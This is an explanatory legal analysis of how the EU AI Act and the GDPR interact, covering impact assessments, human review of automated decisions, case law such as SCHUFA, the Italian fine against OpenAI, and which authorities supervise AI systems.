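Many systems need only a DPIA. FPF's examples are social media recommender systems and behavioural advertising systems, which may call for a DPIA even though the 2021 list of high-risk uses did not include them. A private manufacturer that uses AI to rank job applicants also needs only a DPIA. Its system is high-risk, but Article 27 does not apply because the manufacturer provides no public service and does not score anyone's credit. A city council using the same software would need both a DPIA and an Article 27 assessment.

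### The debate on the FRIA's narrow scope

Speakers disagreed about these limits at the Brussels Privacy Symposium in October 2024, which FPF organised with the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre. Zanfir-Fortuna welcomed the participants but was not on the panel about risk. Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban (2024) summarise that panel's discussion in *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024*.

Maryant Fernández Pérez of the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised the FRIA for leaving out areas that matter to consumers. She also objected to using technical standards as evidence that a system respects fundamental rights, because standardisation bodies do not exist to serve consumers. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act as a policy adviser in the European Parliament, recalled the other negotiating parties at first rejecting the FRIA altogether. She was satisfied that it covers some of the most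 sensitive uses, including those by public authorities, banks and insurers.

Caroli's account explains why the scope is narrow, but not why a private employer should be exempt from the duty when a council is not. Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft offered a partial answer, arguing that DPIAs already deal with harm to human rights and that attention from data protection authorities has made them more robust. On that view, the manufacturer's DPIA should already examine ethnic discrimination. But DPIAs are not public, as Hoet acknowledged, so a rejected applicant would probably never see it. Niels van Dijk of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel added that neither judgments nor guidelines explain what a "risk to rights" is. If he is right, how much a DPIA covers beyond privacy depends a good deal on who writes it.

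### Why human oversight may not be enough

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. These requirements might seem to mean that a decision made with such a system can never be "solely" automated, so Article 22 GDPR never applies.

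In 2022, FPF answered "not necessarily". Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, but the deployer must ensure it happens. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, authorities look at whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, what the internal policies say, and whether staff have learned to consider anything beyond the algorithm's recommendation. The EDPB also considers token human involvement insufficient.

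FPF relied partly on a Portuguese decision about a university that monitored online exams. The software flagged suspicious behaviour, and a member of staff then judged the case. The university had given its teachers no instructions, and it was unclear which parameters led to a flag. *From data subjects to data suspects*, a journal article on exam monitoring, reports that the Portuguese authority doubted this was genuine human intervention, because staff had little basis for forming their own view. FPF concludes that a reviewer with the power to decide also needs training or clear instructions on when to follow the system.

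The conclusion is sensible, but the decision only weakly supports it. The authority expressed doubt about the human role but did not analyse Article 22 further. It treated the missing instructions mainly as a failure to define the purpose and minimise the data. The Italian authority considered a similar tool not fully automated, so Article 22 did not apply.

The AI Act lists exam monitoring as a high-risk use, and the Spanish university quality agency ANECA (2026) has reminded rectors that this use requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. From December 2027, a public university could buy a system with every human oversight tool that Article 14 requires and file its FRIA on time. It could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if its lecturers failed every flagged student without watching the recordings.

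### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice has since strengthened the argument. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, SCHUFA would not tell her how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrets. The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

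A system therefore still falls under Article 22 if the person who makes the final decision mostly follows the score. If the bank's loan officers refuse nearly everyone below 40, the score is likely to count as the decision. The bank would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as necessity for a contract, and would usually have to let applicants contest the result before someone who can change it. FPF observed in 2022 that courts and authorities generally did not treat predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. Since SCHUFA, this is no longer true of scores that largely determine the outcome.

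The judgment also complicates FPF's map of roles. If a credit agency runs the system and sells only the scores, the agency makes the Article 22 decision, even though the bank turns the customer away. The agency is probably also the deployer under the AI Act, because it operates the system. The agency, not the bank, would then have to carry out the FRIA.

François Biltgen, a judge at the Court, said in a November 2024 speech, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, that opaque systems require more and more blind trust from both their users and the people they affect. A loan officer who cannot tell why an applicant scored 38 has little reason to overrule the system.

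### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

In their 2022 slides, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna drew attention to a question that an Austrian court had just referred to the Court of Justice in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and the Austrian court asked what a company must disclose about the logic of a credit score and whether trade secrets are a reason to refuse. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Automated decision-making*.

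The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) GDPR requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. For example, the bank could tell an applicant that €200 more in monthly income would have raised the score from 38 to 43. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Authorities in Austria and Iceland had already ordered explanations of individual scores, as FPF reported in 2022.

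Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) calls this right narrower than Article 15(1)(h) GDPR. It does cover fewer types of system, but it also covers decisions that a human makes with help from AI, for which most authorities do not require a detailed explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. A loan applicant refused automatically would therefore use the GDPR, while one refused by a loan officer who had genuinely weighed the system's score would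 use Article 86.

It is less clear when that right begins. Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, because the European Union postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in another chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and an applicant could hardly rely on Article 86 before those rules apply in December 2027.

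### FPF's 2022 proposals and the adopted Act

In its analysis, FPF identified several gaps in the proposal and suggested ways to close them. The adopted Act addressed some of these points, though it is unknown whether FPF influenced those changes.

| Gap or proposal in 2022 | Adopted AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training for people who oversee a system | Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)) | Closed for high-risk systems |
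| Notice to people when AI only supports a human decision | Deployers must inform them (Article 26(11)) | Closed for Annex III uses |
| Data quality and accuracy duties for deployers | Input data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, if the deployer controls them (Article 26(4)) | Partly closed |
| More of the uses already litigated under the GDPR on the high-risk list | Emotion recognition added; behavioural advertising and tax fraud detection still missing | Partly closed |
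| Redress where a system uses no personal data | Right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to an explanation (Article 86) | Partly closed |
| General duty for providers to help deployers comply with the GDPR | Instructions for use, for high-risk systems only | Open |
| Human intervention and a right to contest decisions outside Article 22 GDPR | Explanation only (Article 86) | Open |

Because providers of other systems have no such duty, deployers of those systems depend on their contracts. An advertiser that needs a DPIA for a targeting system has no right under the AI Act to learn the system's error rates. The AI Omnibus specifies component suppliers' duties to providers of high-risk systems but leaves deployers' duties in Article 26 unchanged.

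The last gap affects individuals more directly. If a loan officer carefully considers the bank's score and then refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply. The applicant can ask for an explanation and, under the GDPR, for the correction of wrong data. But neither law entitles the applicant to have a second person reconsider the refusal.

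## Data protection authorities as supervisors of AI

In her 2023 article *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*, Zanfir-Fortuna argues that data protection authorities acted before other regulators because generative AI needs large amounts of personal data, and data protection law already applied. They did not have to wait for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

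Her main evidence comes from Italy and South Korea. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. South Korea's authority fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, roughly €2,500, for failing to report a data breach. Other investigations were still open. The authorities shared concerns that OpenAI had no clear lawful ground for training, told people too little, could not correct false statements about them and did not protect children's data well enough.

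*The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023), an unsigned Future of Privacy Forum post on a Tokyo symposium, also mentions a joint Canadian investigation and a Japanese warning letter. It reports that John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, explained the authorities' motive by saying they did not want to miss the moment as they had with social media and online advertising.

### What became of the Italian case

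On 11 April 2023, the Italian authority ordered the ban suspended on condition that OpenAI made the changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of that month. The authority continued its investigation and, in a decision dated 2 November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million. This was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, informed people poorly, failed to report a data breach and had no age checks. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

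The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to one lead authority, in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

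The Italian authority argued that only continuing infringements, not completed ones, had to move to Ireland. The court disagreed and, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, held that a case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the allegations survive and should now pass to the Irish authority. No appeal is known.

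### Whether later enforcement supports her thesis

Data protection authorities have issued few formal decisions on AI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) counted one final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, issued in Italy. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations, and an EDPB task force had published only preliminary views.

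The same commentary credits the authorities with changing how companies behave. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause training on Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Italy still bans the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

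Authorities have continued to act on newer products. The Italian authority fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's article *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

Zanfir-Fortuna's thesis holds up well as an account of who regulates generative AI in practice. In February 2026, a year after the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no regulatory action under them. The thesis would be weaker if "regulating" meant settling what the law requires, because Meta's pause and X's promise bind only those companies, and the one decision that addressed the legal basis for training ChatGPT no longer stands.

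Another limit is enforcement abroad. Several authorities fined Clearview AI for scraping photographs but have had difficulty collecting the money. Zanfir-Fortuna told Tech Policy Press, in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, that such enforcement is "virtually impossible without the support of local authorities for the sanctioned company".

### How the AI Act assigns supervision

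Article 70 of the AI Act lets each member state choose its market surveillance authorities, rather than simply giving the role to the data protection authorities that already supervised AI. A state that appoints several must name one as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

Article 74(8) limits that choice for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. For these systems, the state must appoint its data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. For banks and insurers, Article 74(6) normally gives the role to the financial supervisor. The bank in the earlier example would therefore answer to the financial supervisor for its scoring system under the AI Act, and to the data protection authority for its use of applicants' data.

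A data protection authority without an AI Act role still has rights under Article 77, which covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the article lets such a body obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If the body cannot tell from the documents whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, it can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The AI Omnibus amended the article to clarify which bodies benefit and how far the cooperation extends.

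In a speech as European Data Protection Supervisor, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) stressed that data protection authorities also keep all their GDPR powers. They can investigate systems outside the high-risk category, where market surveillance authorities have much less to enforce.

| | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
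| Scope | Personal data, with or without AI | AI systems, with or without personal data |
| Main tools | Access to data and premises; orders to stop processing or erase data | Access to documentation, data sets and, under conditions, source code; orders to correct, withdraw or recall a system |
| Highest fines | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
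| Complaints | Must investigate and tell the complainant the outcome | Must take the complaint into account, but owes no decision on it |
| Independence | Complete independence, with its own staff and budget | Must act independently and without bias, but can be part of a government |

The two kinds of authority have powers suited to different problems. If a hiring system ranks women too low, a market surveillance authority can make the provider correct it for every customer, while a data protection authority can stop one employer from using it on applicants.

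### Should data protection authorities have the job?

In its Statement 3/2024, the EDPB recommended appointing data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for the AI systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act, considering them for other high-risk uses that affect personal data, and making them the single points of contact. Longinidou sets out the reasons in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, an analysis for the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA). These authorities already combine legal, technical and operational knowledge, and the GDPR and the AI Act both contain principles such as transparency and fairness.

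Data protection authorities have a stronger legal guarantee of independence than market surveillance authorities, so Longinidou also understates the case for them by considering the two comparably autonomous. Article 8(3) of the EU Charter requires an independent authority to monitor compliance with data protection rules, and the Court of Justice has enforced that independence against governments. The Charter doesn't guarantee the independence of market surveillance authorities. The difference matters most when the state itself uses the AI system, for example to assess asylum applications, which probably explains Article 74(8) of the AI Act. It matters less when a private company uses hiring software.

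Well before the AI Act was adopted, experts disagreed about whether data protection authorities should be its main enforcers. FPF and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, held a closed roundtable in Brussels on 9 November 2022 with officials, industry and civil society. *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, Michelakaki's account of the event for FPF, reports that some participants wanted the authorities as the main enforcers, while others thought they should be neither the sole nor the main enforcers. Some experts said the authorities often lacked the resources and expertise. Participants also warned that letting each state choose its enforcer would fragment enforcement, and some called for enforcement at EU level.

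The concern about resources is justified. PPC Land reports that Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. The shortage of AI specialists is a weaker objection, because any other supervisor, including a new agency, would face it too. Member states told each other in 2025 that demand for such staff exceeds supply.

The need for product safety expertise is a better argument against having data protection authorities supervise AI. Checking whether a provider tested its system properly, or whether a medical device with AI is safe, has little to do with personal data. Longinidou adds that giving them this role could blur the line between the GDPR and the AI Act. They might also look mainly for data problems. Some member states had a similar worry about impact assessments, where companies might regularly favour data protection interests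 because they know them better than other rights. A sensible division would give data protection authorities the uses that judge individual people, such as hiring, and leave regulated products to existing safety authorities.

### What the member states chose

Most governments have not followed the EDPB's advice on the single point of contact. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight single points of contact, three of which still awaited final adoption. Only Luxembourg's was a data protection authority. Italy had chosen its cybersecurity agency, Latvia a consumer protection body and Spain a new AI agency. Ireland's was a government minister, who could not serve as a data protection authority in any member state.

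In its February 2026 review of the prohibitions, FPF found that enforcement was split both across member states and among several bodies within one state. In France, the data protection authority, CNIL, is responsible for five of the bans, including those on predictive policing and on emotion recognition at work. The audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate handle manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Ireland has spread enforcement more widely, with some 15 authorities designated by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025). A bill published in February 2026 would assign the bans to the central bank, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority, with a new AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them by August.

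For example, if a call centre in France monitored its agents' emotions, CNIL would enforce both the AI Act's ban and the GDPR. Under the Irish bill, the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce the ban, and the data protection authority would enforce the GDPR.

By April, the Commission's list still had no single point of contact for France. Whether the Irish office opened on time is unconfirmed. Germany chose the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency's *Single Point of Contact* describes its coordinating role. Wiewiórowski says many early commentators took his own appointment as supervisor of the EU institutions' AI as a hint to the member states. The member states chose differently mainly because they have a whole market to supervise.

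The latest count, from the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, is dated 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. By then, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Another twelve had taken partial steps, and six had designated no authority.

### What moved to the Commission's AI Office

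The calls in 2022 for enforcement at EU level have partly succeeded. The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, it is now also the only body that can enforce the AI Act against two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both;
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

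National authorities still supervise the exceptions to the first group, which include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

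OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. The Irish data protection authority supervises it under the GDPR. An employer that uses ChatGPT to screen applicants remains under its national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, accept binding commitments and impose fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. This avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that ended the Italian case, at least under the AI Act. But the AI Office is part of the Commission and lacks the independence that the Charter guarantees to data protection authorities.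 The EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act.

### Two investigations and two fines for one act

When member states debated the AI Act and the GDPR in March 2025, some feared that a deployer could infringe both laws and face sanctions under each for the same action (Council of the EU, *Main takeaways from the debate on the AI Act and the GDPR*, 2025). They asked for consistent interpretation and continuous dialogue between the authorities. Member states broadly agreed on national cooperation mechanisms, such as joint task forces or written agreements, to prevent contradictory decisions.

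Article 50 of the Charter prohibits trying or punishing someone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. It can also cover administrative fines if they are severe enough, as large fines under the GDPR or the AI Act probably are. The Court of Justice decides whether two offences are the same by comparing the facts rather than their legal classification. But in *bpost* (2022), where a postal company faced proceedings from both its sector regulator and the competition authority, the Court accepted that a second set of proceedings can be justified. The law must make the duplication foreseeable, the two sets of rules must pursue different aims, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty must fit the seriousness of the conduct.

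Suppose the Irish data protection authority fines the call centre €200,000 for analysing its agents' voices without a lawful ground, and the Workplace Relations Commission then considers a €300,000 fine for the same software under the AI Act. The Commission could probably still impose a fine, because the AI Act's ban and the GDPR have partly different aims, but it would have to take the first €200,000 into account. A fine on the software's provider would not raise this problem, because the provider is a different company, and neither would a GDPR fine for losing the recordings in a data breach, because that is a different act.

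Article 99(7) of the AI Act expressly requires authorities to consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws. The GDPR has no equally specific rule. If the data protection authority decides second, it has to rely on the GDPR's general list of mitigating factors and on the Charter.

The duties to cooperate are also uneven. A market surveillance authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights must inform the bodies covered by Article 77 and cooperate with them. The Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms* that a competition authority must consult the data protection authority before it decides whether a company has complied with the GDPR, and the same duty should apply to market surveillance authorities. The AI Office, however, may use the information it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. On a literal reading,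 it could not give its ChatGPT file to the Irish data protection authority for a GDPR case.

Coordination is easier when one body supervises both data protection and AI, but the limit on double punishment still applies. CNIL would have to justify fining the call centre under both laws and decide how freely its own staff can share information. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who has both roles for the EU institutions, has put AI Act supervision in a separate unit and in March 2026 was considering new internal rules on how the two sides should cooperate.
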